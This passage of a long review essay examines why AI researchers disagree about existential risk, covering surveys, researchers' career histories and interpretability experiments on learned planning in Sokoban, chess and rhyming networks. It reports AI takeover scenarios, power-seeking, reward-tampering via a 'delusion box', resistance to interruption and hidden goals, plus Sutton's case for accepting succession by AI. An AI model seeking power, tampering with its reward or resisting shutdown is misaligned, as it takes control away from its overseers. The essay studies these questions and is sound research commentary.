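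Field's abstract also misstates a figure that bears on the community explanation. It says that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Since 63% had at most heard of it, at least the other 37% must have heard of it.

Among people who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of those who knew less about it. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it. But knowing about instrumental convergence had only a weak negative correlation (−0.23) with thinking the risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that view.

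He also ran a small experiment on whether reading the arguments changes people's minds. Each person read one of four passages, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. One passage was Russell's summary of the alignment problem, two were other warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI misuse that didn't mention existential risk. People became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to rule out chance, and they reacted similarly to very different passages.

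This result counts slightly against the idea that people are unconcerned only because nobody has shown them the arguments. It is weaker evidence about the effect of training, because reading an essay for five minutes is very different from building planners for years. A randomized experiment is still the right kind of test, but nobody seems to have run one using a full course in decision theory or reinforcement learning.

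### The large surveys

Two much larger surveys could have compared subfields far more precisely. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report answers from 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023. They asked which area of AI each person had worked in longest, but they used the replies only to study how fast each area was progressing and don't report views on risk by area. They have released anonymized data, so if it includes those replies, someone could make the comparison with little effort.

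The differences they report are mostly small. The median researcher gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, in both universities and companies, and seniority made little difference. On a question about AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, the median answer was 10% among people who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who took it in Europe or North America. Most surveys that look for an effect of formal training would therefore have to account for region.

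Researchers who had thought more about the effects of very intelligent machines seem to have been more worried. Grace and colleagues report that 71% of them gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about it. Another table in the same appendix lists a median of 5% for both groups, which can't be right if 71% of one group gave more than 10%. On the extinction question the medians were 9% and 5%, so the direction of the difference is probably correct, but its size is doubtful. Grace and colleagues also point out that worried people may think about the subject because they are worried.

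In a question close to the dispute about instrumental convergence, the researchers judged how likely it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. The median researcher gave only one trait, taking actions to gain power, less than an even chance. Yet 54% said that Russell's argument, that a powerful AI gives you what you ask for instead of what you want, describes a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Many researchers therefore seem to accept that AI could have a badly specified objective without expecting it to seek power. The theorems about optimal planners connect these two ideas, and answers by subfield would be most useful here.

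The other large survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), from University College London, analyses 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. The researchers found respondents through papers in four categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. They could have compared these categories but report no results for them. They compared respondents by gender, employer, optimism, attitude to the public, and whether they considered artificial general intelligence inevitable.

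Only 3% of respondents named existential risk when asked for the one thing that most worried them about AI. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation each drew about three times as many answers. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers by hand, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% was much the same in universities and companies. Slightly more respondents, 4%, named alignment and control. Adding the answers about advanced AI, safety in general and human disempowerment brings the total to at most 12%.

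This is consistent with the 2023 survey, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might still worry most about fake videos, which already exist. O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking researchers for a probability of extinction treats them as forecasters and hides their uncertainty. But asking for their single greatest worry leaves out their other worries, so neither question alone shows how dangerous a researcher thinks AI is.

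In both studies, researchers' views of risk were easier to connect with their forecasts than with their employers or fields. Among researchers who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. Gates's interviews showed a similar link between expecting advanced AI and accepting the arguments about it. Neither study shows whether the forecasts came before the views of risk.

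Surveys of single fields can't fill the gap because they ask different questions. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 36% of 327 computational linguists agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Nobody put that question to roboticists. They also cite a forecasting project in which AI specialists gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Specialists in nuclear and biological risks gave 2%, and people with a record of accurate forecasting gave 0.38%. The two groups of specialists differed less from each other than either did from the forecasters.

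### Where the arguments part

Surveys mostly collect conclusions, but in *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) study the reasoning behind them. They used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026 into premises, including those a speaker seemed to rely on without stating, and to sort each premise into one of five types. They then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one, over 9,000 pairs, to find the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if another disagreement were settled.

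| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: what leads to what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast: what will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual: what is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative: what is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional: what a word means | about 5% | about 4% |

LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, one of the pairs, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether a world with many good AIs could recover from a disaster, and whether the history of countermeasures applies when there is no second chance, none of which is a question about the mathematics of agents.

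Koçak and colleagues describe the main division across the whole debate as one between design and emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as something people design, which therefore lacks the drives evolution gave us, while pessimists tend to see a process whose abilities and failures its makers can't fully foresee. This fits the claim about home formalisms fairly well, since someone who writes down an objective and a planner by hand designs the agent's goals, while someone who trains a network finds out afterwards what it has learned. But LeCun, who trained networks for most of his career, is on the side of design. Koçak and colleagues don't compare speakers by training or make any claim about why they argue as they do.

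The finding that few disagreements are about values makes one alternative to the training explanation less likely, namely that optimists simply care less about the distant future or more about progress. The result on definitions is more surprising, given how much alignment researchers have argued over what counts as search or as an optimizer. Podcast guests may avoid such arguments because they are speaking to a general audience. The method is also limited because one host chose all the guests and language models decided what counted as a disagreement. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found none that were invented, but they did not check how the arguments were compared with one another.

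Safety researchers disagree about similar things. *Big Picture AI Safety* presents interviews with 17 of them from 2023 and early 2024. Seven accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI at least in part, and two explicitly rejected it. Some complained that the field had relied too much on theoretical argument. Nobody from Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute took part, so the people most likely to defend the theory were missing. All 17 took existential risk from AI seriously enough to work on it, which suggests that belonging to the community doesn't determine what its members think the danger is.

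Daniel Filan remembered that many people once expected general AI to resemble AlphaGo, because that was the breakthrough everyone was excited about. Now they expect it to resemble a language model. If he is right, researchers base their picture of future AI partly on whatever has recently worked, and people with quite different training can change their views at the same time.

### Discipline and judgment in other sciences

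Researchers in other sciences have tested the link between discipline and views of risk more directly. In *Politics and Scientific Expertise* (1993), Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear waste. Life scientists saw greater risks from it than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their discipline, scientists at universities and in state or local government also saw greater risks than those who worked for federal organizations or private laboratories, or as business consultants. If a survey asked AI researchers only about their formal training, differences caused by their employers might look like effects of that training.

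The economist William Nordhaus found a much larger gap in *Expert Opinion on Climatic Change* (1994). He asked 19 experts how much economic damage they would expect from particular amounts of warming. The natural scientists' estimates were 20 to 30 times as high as those of mainstream economists. Because Nordhaus specified the warming, different forecasts of warming can't explain the gap. A survey about AI could similarly describe one system in full, including how it was trained and whether it plans, and ask researchers from each tradition what it would do about its off switch. However, Nordhaus's survey was even smaller than most of those about AI, and it could not show whether economics had made the economists less worried.

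Studies of economics students have tried to separate the effects of training from those of selection. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had students play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. About 60% of economics students betrayed their partner, compared with 39% of other students. The researchers also asked students at the start and end of a term whether they would do things like return a lost envelope of money. Those who had taken a course with a game theorist became more cynical than those who had studied astronomy, which suggests the course had some effect.

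Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier reached the opposite conclusion in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* (2003). Every term, students at the University of Zurich could choose to give money to two funds for needy students. Frey and Meier used records of the same students' gifts over several years and found that studying economics didn't make them less generous. The difference in giving between economics students and others came from who chose the subject. Ash and colleagues' study of federal judges, who were admitted to an economics course in the order they applied, is better evidence that training can change professional judgments. Those judgments are closer to forecasts about AI than gifts to a student fund are.

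## Research careers: shared training, changed methods and changed minds

The studies of economics students could separate training from selection because they followed the same people over time. Nobody has done this with AI researchers, but many of them have left dated papers, essays and interviews. These sometimes show whether a person worried about AI before or after learning the mathematics they use.

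| Researchers | Early formal work | First public concern | Formal work that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and his institute | None | About 2000–2001 | Decision theory from about 2003, an "agent foundations" agenda in 2014 |
| Russell | A standard textbook (1995), inferring goals from behaviour (1998) | A question in the textbook, open alarm by 2014 | Robots that are unsure of their objective, from 2016 |
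| Hutter's students and collaborators | AIXI and its variants, from about 2000 | 2008 or earlier, for Shane Legg | Safety research at DeepMind, from about 2016 |
| Byrnes | Physics | About 2019 | Brain-like reinforcement learning, with a long series in 2022 |

### Yudkowsky and Bayes

Eliezer Yudkowsky was worried about AI risk first. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then under another name, in 2000 to build a self-improving AI that would be friendly to people. Around 2001 he wrote a treatise of more than 270 pages on how to do it. He had never been to university, and he later said that at the time he was collecting clever techniques and didn't think intelligence had mathematical laws.

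Yudkowsky liked Bayesian reasoning before he knew what it was. In *My Bayesian Enlightenment* (2008), he recalls a puzzle in which a mathematician says that she has two children and that at least one is a boy, and the task is to find the chance that both are boys. The usual answer is 1/3, because three of the four equally likely families include a boy and only one of those three has two. Yudkowsky answered 1/2. He reasoned that a mother with a boy and a girl could just as easily have mentioned the girl, so only half of the mixed families would produce that remark. When someone called this the Bayesian answer, he was amazed that there was any other kind. "As far as I can tell, I was born that way," he writes. This is good evidence of a selection effect, at least in his choice of mathematics.

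Yudkowsky then changed his approach to the problem after reading *Probability Theory*, a textbook in which the physicist E. T. Jaynes presents the rules of probability as laws that nobody can break without running into paradox. Yudkowsky had trusted his plans for friendly AI because he couldn't see why they would fail. After comparing them with Jaynes's standard, he threw them all out. He began to study probability and decision theory, hoping to extend them to agents that modify themselves, and his institute's later work on agent foundations grew out of this. He was already worried about AI, but the formalism probably made him more pessimistic, because it convinced him that a plan with no visible flaws could still be fatal.

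Yudkowsky isn't sure whether he read Jaynes before or after he realized how badly he had gone wrong. A reader's comment on his essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) dates the realization to late 2002. Jaynes's book may have caused his caution if he read it first, but if the realization came first, the book only gave him a standard for a caution he already felt.

### From AIXI to DeepMind

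Shane Legg argued with Yudkowsky in the comments on that essay. Legg wrote his doctoral thesis under Marcus Hutter, the inventor of the ideal Bayesian agent AIXI, and co-founded DeepMind in 2010. He thought solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving it first would lose the race. He said it would be better to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, because a machine that will "only probably kill us" is better than one that almost certainly will. Yudkowsky replied that friendliness isn't a part one can add to a working design. Both men used Bayesian mathematics and thought AI could kill everyone, but Legg helped to build it while Yudkowsky held back from doing so.

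*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, quotes Legg's 2011 estimate of the chance of human extinction from badly made AI as "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." Jan Leike, who completed a doctorate under Hutter in 2016, has since led safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2023 he put the chance of catastrophe between 10% and 90%. The page promotes a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, so it includes statements of alarm and leaves out calm ones.

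The mathematics of AIXI did lead some of Hutter's collaborators to identify specific dangers. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau considered an agent with a "delusion box" that lets it choose what it observes. They argued that a reward-seeking agent would use the box to give itself perfect rewards, much as AIXI would take over the coffee robot's reward wire.

Orseau, who had studied ideal planners, later joined DeepMind, where he worked with Stuart Armstrong on *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). If a person sometimes takes control of the coffee robot in the corridor to steer it away from a wet floor, the robot might learn to avoid the corridor or the person. Orseau and Armstrong's result about model-free learning was reassuring. They proved that a robot using Q-learning does not learn this avoidance in the long run, because each update is calculated as if the robot will take the best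 available action next, even if a person is about to make it do something else.

Orseau's questions seem to have come from the formalism. It is harder to tell whether Legg and Leike became worried about AI risk while working with Hutter or chose to work with him because they were already worried. The dates of their papers are consistent with both explanations.

### Russell and Byrnes

Stuart Russell knew the relevant mathematics long before he campaigned about AI risk. His textbook with Peter Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), taught students to think of AI as the design of rational agents. Near the end of the book, he and Norvig asked what would happen if the field succeeded, but Russell only made this question central to his work almost twenty years later.

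In 1998 Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. For example, a program that observed people carrying coffee slowly over a thick carpet could infer that they care about spills. He was interested in it partly as a way to study animal and human behaviour. In 2014 he and three physicists, including Stephen Hawking, published an article warning that people weren't taking the risks of superintelligent machines seriously enough. Two years later, he and his colleagues studied robots with off switches, using the idea that a machine can learn what people want from what they do. The 2020 edition of the textbook dropped the assumption that an AI knows its true objective. By 2025, Russell was calling the competition to build general AI "a race towards the edge of a cliff".

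His worry therefore changed his mathematics, at least in the later part of his career. The textbook's readership also weakens the claim that learning a formalism makes people worried. A large share of AI researchers read it as students, including many who think the danger is small.

Steve Byrnes trained as a physicist, so his first formalism was not one of the three. He was writing about AI safety by 2019 and studied the brain to work out what kind of AI people might eventually build. His views on model-based reinforcement learning seem to have followed from that forecast. Physics may have given him a taste for simple underlying mechanisms, but many physicists with that taste don't share his views on AI.

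### Sutton, Barto and Silver

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto are the closest the field has to a controlled comparison. Barto supervised Sutton's doctoral thesis, which the encyclopedia article *Richard S. Sutton* dates to 1984, and together they wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They shared the 2024 Turing Award for work that began in the 1980s, according to Amii's *Rich Sutton awarded A.M. Turing Award for Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025).

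Barto signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* of May 2023, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement is only one sentence, and his later comments are mild. He told Brodsky after the award, in *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*, that alignment was "a non-trivial problem" and that he had no prescription for it. He wants engineers to specify reward functions carefully so that systems don't do something unexpected. He also sees no use in making human-level AI a goal.

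Sutton thinks AI will replace people as the dominant intelligence, and that we should welcome this. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, he gave a four-part argument that AI or augmented humans will inevitably succeed us:

1. No government or organization can make humanity agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
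4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Most of this argument could appear in a pessimist's essay. The last step resembles instrumental convergence, although Sutton bases it on what he thinks happens over time rather than on a theorem about optimal policies. It is also the weakest step, because an intelligent system might have no goals of its own, or people might own it and keep the power for themselves.

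Sutton disagrees with the pessimists about how to feel about the result. He describes designed intelligence as the fourth great stage of the universe, after dust, stars and life, and says we can choose whether to see AIs as our offspring. Patel replied that people would want to know what kind of offspring they were getting, just as a Russian who disliked the tsar should have asked what kind of revolution was coming. Sutton agreed that we should try to make the future good and that change should be voluntary. But he is open to change because he thinks the current situation is "pretty bad" and humanity's record is far from perfect. He also distrusts anyone who wants to control the whole future.

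Sutton's position has been stable. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a February talk, Sutton (2026) rejects centralized control "based on fear/safety" and says we should embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has also argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical.

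The difference between Sutton and Barto therefore has little to do with the mathematics of reward. Their values matter a great deal, although Koçak and colleagues found that values explained few of the disagreements on one podcast.

Sutton also complicates the idea that model-free training makes people relaxed about planning, because he thinks a mind needs a model of what its actions do. In a lecture reported in The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he described a design called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An OaK agent identifies features of its experience, sets itself the problem of producing one of them, and learns a way of behaving, called an option, that does so. It then learns what each option leads to. A coffee robot might detect the click of a cup on a saucer, practise producing it, and learn where it ends up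 after doing so. Later it could plan in whole deliveries instead of single steps.

No one can yet build a large version, because neural networks still have trouble learning continually without forgetting. But it would learn from its own experience, set its own subproblems and plan in pursuit of reward, which is very close to the kind of AI that Byrnes fears. He and Sutton broadly agree about which kind of AI is coming and about the limits of language models, but Byrnes expects a catastrophe while Sutton sees a reason for pride.

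Sutton does worry about hidden goals, though mainly as a danger to AIs themselves. He told Patel that a digital mind might send out copies of itself to learn and then absorb what they had learned. That knowledge could contain viruses or hidden goals that take over the mind and destroy it.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, was Sutton's doctoral student and wrote an essay with him in 2025 about AI that learns from experience. Silver signed the extinction statement, as did Sutton's own teacher, but Sutton argues that we should accept being succeeded by AI.

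### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. LeCun worked in Hinton's group in Toronto in the 1980s and was later Bengio's colleague at Bell Labs. Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction statement. In an Axios interview, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), LeCun called fears of extinction "extremely destructive" and said AI was just another set of tools.

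Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. In 2024 he put the existential risk at more than 50%. In an interview reported in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he said the chance of a takeover was "very likely more than 1%". The two statements don't conflict, but each alone would give a very different impression of him. Fortune reports that he expects a superintelligent AI to want to survive and gain control, and since August 2025 he has proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" so that it would care for us. In June 2026 he was still asking what kind of beings people are creating, according to Fortune (2026).

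One of his main arguments is about hardware. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), Bengio credits Hinton with explaining why a machine that had learned only the principles of human intelligence would quickly surpass us. Computers calculate exactly and can share what they have learned almost immediately, while human speech carries about 39 bits per second. At that rate, reading out a terabyte of data, roughly the size of a large neural network, would take about 6,500 years. A connection between data centres at 100 gigabits per second could send it in 80 seconds. This argument doesn't depend on whether the machine plans, learns from reward or reasons like a Bayesian.

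LeCun doesn't think human intelligence is a limit for machines either. In the conversation *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says there is "no question" that machines will one day match people in every domain. GZERO Media's *AI's existential risks* reports that Bengio considers the divide between him and LeCun overplayed and thinks they differ partly over timing.

Even if LeCun and Bengio agreed on when human-level AI would arrive, they would probably still disagree about whether engineers could keep it under control. Bengio estimated in 2023, with 90% confidence, that it would arrive in 5 to 20 years. LeCun told Axios that current methods won't get there "for quite a while", but Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he had been hopeful about reaching human level within 5 to 10 years by other methods. He expects such systems to be safe by construction,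 and compares the problem to making aircraft safe.

People trained in the same field may also disagree about what caution requires. Bengio recalls that in 1939 two physicists, Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, looked at the same physics and discussed whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi gave it about a 10% chance and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility. Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen and prepare for it.

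These comparisons show that people with the same training can reach opposite conclusions, but not that training has no effect. To measure the effect of a formalism, someone would have to check whether pairs of researchers who share one agree about AI risk more often than pairs who don't.

### Turner and his own theorem

Alex Turner's belief in instrumental convergence led him to develop the mathematics that later made that belief precise. He recalls that in the summer of 2019 he was determined to prove that instrumental convergence exists, although he hadn't found the right definitions and couldn't imagine what the final theorems would say. In late 2020 he still thought his definitions were an excellent way to understand power-seeking.

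By 2022 he was arguing that reward shapes a network without giving it a goal. He has since added a warning to older writing in which he treated reward functions as goals, and has discouraged people from using results about optimal policies to predict what training will produce.

Turner's essays from 2022 suggest that thinking about how people acquire values was an important reason he changed his mind. Yudkowsky often compares AI training to evolution, but Turner thinks a single human life is a better comparison. Evolution happened once, whereas billions of people have grown up and acquired values. A life also involves many small updates to one learner, as AI training does. Turner admits that brains and artificial networks differ, but he thinks the comparison with evolution is weaker in nearly every respect.

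Turner kept using the formalism of reinforcement learning throughout this change, but he turned from asking which policy is best to asking what each update does. His beliefs about training seem to have changed along with that question, and it is hard to say which changed first. He developed the new ideas with Quintin Pope, who may also have persuaded him.

Turner kept part of the old conclusion but now finds it more hopeful. He argues that an AI that comes to care about bananas early in training will try to steer the rest of its training to preserve that value, because losing it would mean fewer bananas. If engineers can teach an AI good values early, the same tendency could help those values last. He considers the argument fairly strong but not airtight.

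### What moved Bengio

Bengio had heard the arguments long before they persuaded him. He told Wiblin in April 2026 that he had known about the risk of losing control of AI for more than a decade, partly through one of his students, David Krueger. In 2019 he read Russell's *Human Compatible* before it was published. He understood the argument but still believed that AI research was on a good path. The Facebook exchange that year fits this account. He took Russell's concerns seriously but didn't change his research.

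ChatGPT, released in November 2022, led Bengio to change his forecast that human-level AI was decades or centuries away. He first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its abilities impressed him more than its failures reassured him. He had spent years trying to give neural networks deliberate, step-by-step reasoning, which he thought was the main thing they lacked. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, apparently without any fundamentally new idea. He had also been working for over two years on a training method that might provide the reasoning ability that was still missing. If greater scale could improve reasoning this much and his method might provide the rest, human-level AI could be close.

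Bengio's assessment of ChatGPT is one of the better pieces of evidence that training can influence a person's view of risk, because he had tried to build what he thought it lacked. He also told Wiblin that he knew neural networks were hard to control, especially after reinforcement learning. But LeCun has similar expertise and also thought language models lacked something essential. In May 2026 he still said they were "not very good at reasoning", even though he accepts that AI can win mathematics olympiads.

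Bengio gives more weight to emotion. He thinks he had ignored the risks because people want to feel good about their work, and that he needed a stronger emotion to overcome this. In 2023 he wrote about his 20-month-old grandson, and in 2026 he told Wiblin that the emotion was love for his children. He looked for people who could reassure him, but their arguments didn't convince him. In 2023 he put the chance of a catastrophe at around 20%.

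Wiblin found explanations of this kind unsatisfying. He pointed out that sceptics say the same about worried people, who may want to believe that their safety work matters. Bengio agreed that people have to answer each argument on its merits. Pride in one's work also does not predict who worries. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis among the signatories, and both run companies trying to build the technology. They might gain from making it sound powerful, as LeCun suspects of AI executives in general, but that motive differs from the one Bengio describes.

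Bengio changed his views on AI risk before he changed his method. He told Goldman that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how to fix the problem. His work on Scientist AI came afterwards.

### Fame, memory and explanation

All these people are famous, at least within their field, and some are famous partly because they changed their minds. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 deep learning researchers become alarmed, and that journalists interview half of them but only 2% of the others. Journalists will then interview 25 alarmed researchers and 19 who aren't, so most of the researchers in the news will be alarmed even though 95% of the field is not. Online communities can distort the picture similarly, because an essay about changing one's mind is more interesting than a statement that one's views haven't changed.

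Relying on people's memories of what they said is another difficulty. Wiblin told Bengio that in 2019 he had apparently called worries about losing control "delusional and fantastical". Bengio denied using those words. Wiblin then remembered the word as "ridiculous", and they agreed that it had probably referred only to the *Terminator* films. Bengio could be right, but both men were reconstructing a remark from seven years earlier, after Bengio's opinion had changed. The 2019 Facebook exchange is therefore better evidence of what he thought at the time than anything he says about it now.

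Even people with good memories can be wrong about why they did something. In an experiment from the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right much more often than the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position when explaining their choice. When asked whether position could have mattered, almost all of them denied it. Turner could be wrong about which argument persuaded him, and Bengio about how much his love for his children influenced him.

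## Experiments on trained systems that test the rival predictions

Experiments can test whether a network plans without relying on a researcher's memory. The arguments about search, reward and shutdown all led to predictions that others could check, and researchers have now checked several of them on trained systems. A prediction counts for more if someone published it before the experiment, so the dates matter as well as the results.

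### Planning without a model

The clearest evidence about internal search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind used model-free reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network to play it. A recurrent network feeds its activations (the numbers it computes) back into itself, so it can store intermediate results. The trained network rivalled programs that plan with a model, and it solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move.

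Play like this could come from planning or from a large stock of good habits. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside such a network to find out which. They counted it as a planner only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

They started with probes, simple classifiers trained to read one fact from a network's activations. One probe used the activations for a single square to predict which way, if any, the agent would next push a box off that square. It did far better than a probe given only the board, so the network had already computed much of the answer. Together, the predictions for all the squares traced routes from boxes to targets, and these routes became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving.

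A probe can also pick up information that a network never uses. For example, a coffee robot's activations might reveal the colour of the kitchen walls even if the colour had no effect on its route. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the activations as well as reading them. They built levels with a short route and a long one. Using patterns from the probe, they added "never go here" along the short route and "go this way" at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer they changed, the agent walked the long way in 90% to 99% of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81%. Patterns from untrained probes worked between 4% and 34% of the time.

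Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) at FAR.AI, a research group in Berkeley, studied a similar network on harder levels in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They could predict over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. The agent sometimes walked in circles early in a level, although every step reduced its reward. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, and about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared when it had six extra steps of computation without a penalty.

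The circles resemble the coffee robot's detour to the button, but the Sokoban agent had millions of chances to find out that pacing pays.

### Is the Sokoban network a mesa-optimizer?

A mesa-optimizer must search using an objective it represents internally, so a network doesn't qualify just by having a plan. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't find a value attached to each plan, and they concluded with low confidence that the network did not generate several plans and choose the best.

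Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* after tracing how the network builds a plan. They found groups of activations, called path channels, that each represent a direction of movement from a square. The network extends paths a few squares at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path hits a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps. If two routes remain, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. Erasing what the network had stored in the path channels reduced its success rate by 58%, compared with 11% for the remaining channels, although there were fewer remaining channels to erase.

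Taufeeque and colleagues say that this settles whether mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist. The evidence for search is good, because the network produces alternatives, discards bad ones and selects one. The evidence for an explicit objective is weaker, because training penalized the agent 0.1 for every step, but the path activations don't record path length. The network tends to choose the shorter route because it connects the box to the target sooner. On a strict reading of the 2019 definition, a preference that exists only in how the search runs is not an objective the network represents. Taufeeque and colleagues count a path's strength as a learned value and describe its difference from the training reward as benign.

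I would call this network a borderline mesa-optimizer and a clear example of learned planning. It shows that training without a model can produce more than habits. However, its plans consist of moves on a grid, so it provides little evidence about whether a more general system would plan to protect itself. Bush and colleagues also leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

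The Sokoban network had memory for intermediate results and a varied environment (900,000 training levels in the FAR.AI version), both of which Hubinger and colleagues expected to encourage search. The result is also consistent with Ivan Vendrov's argument that training doesn't favour search, because he made an exception for random mazes, which are close to Sokoban.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, a leading neural chess engine, normally searches through possible continuations before it moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), including Stuart Russell, studied the engine's move-choosing network without that search. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved in a single pass but a weaker version could not.

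They used activation patching, running the network on a puzzle and on a copy with one small change, such as an extra piece, that affected which move was best. They then copied one square's activations from the altered run into the original and measured how much less likely the network was to choose the right move. The square where the player's following move would land was unusually important. On average, replacing its activations had an effect equivalent to cutting the right move's probability from 50% to 13%. A probe could also identify that following move with 92% accuracy, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network identified the move's landing square with only 15% accuracy.

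Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that it considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead.

But this network had learned from records of an earlier version's tree search. It was imitating a planner, so it is weaker evidence than the Sokoban result that planning can appear without a planner to imitate. It may be a better guide to language models, which learn from text written by people who plan.

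Even when a network finds the right plan, it may not follow it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer of the same network favoured the right move but the final output did not. Almost half of the solutions ended in checkmate. The look-ahead worked normally, but later layers shifted towards safer moves and away from sacrifices. Pushing the network's activations against that shift led it to solve 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong.

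Those mistakes would surprise a researcher who pictured this network as a pure optimizer, and the look-ahead would surprise one who pictured it as a set of habits. Turner and Pope's idea that several influences compete over a decision fits these results better, though it did not predict which influence would win.

### Planning a rhyme

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic found evidence that a language model can plan ahead, even though it writes one token at a time. They examined Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a couplet about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model wrote that his hunger was like a starving rabbit. Activations for "rabbit" and "habit" appeared at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" activations there, the model changed the middle of the line to lead up to "habit".

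They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. But they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may improvise in the other poems, or their method may have missed some plans.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word causes it to write that word and also shapes the words before it. For example, a model planning to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a". They found that this ability grew with size among Qwen-3 models, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead when writing couplets.

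Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that probes can mislead. In the largest models of three open families, probes could detect the coming rhyme in the activations at the line break. But when Ma and Rui replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme, the rhyme changed in only one of the three models, Gemma-3-27B, where the replacement worked up to 63% of the time. The other two kept using the last word of the first line. The experiments in *What's the plan?* also redirected rhymes in many models, but Ma and Rui report that most of those models likewise relied on that last word.

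Choosing "rabbit" several words before writing it is a form of planning, contrary to LeCun's claim that language models don't plan. But it is not good evidence for a mesa-optimizer, because nobody has identified a score the model uses to compare rhymes, or a goal that lasts beyond the poem.

### Why general agents need to understand their world

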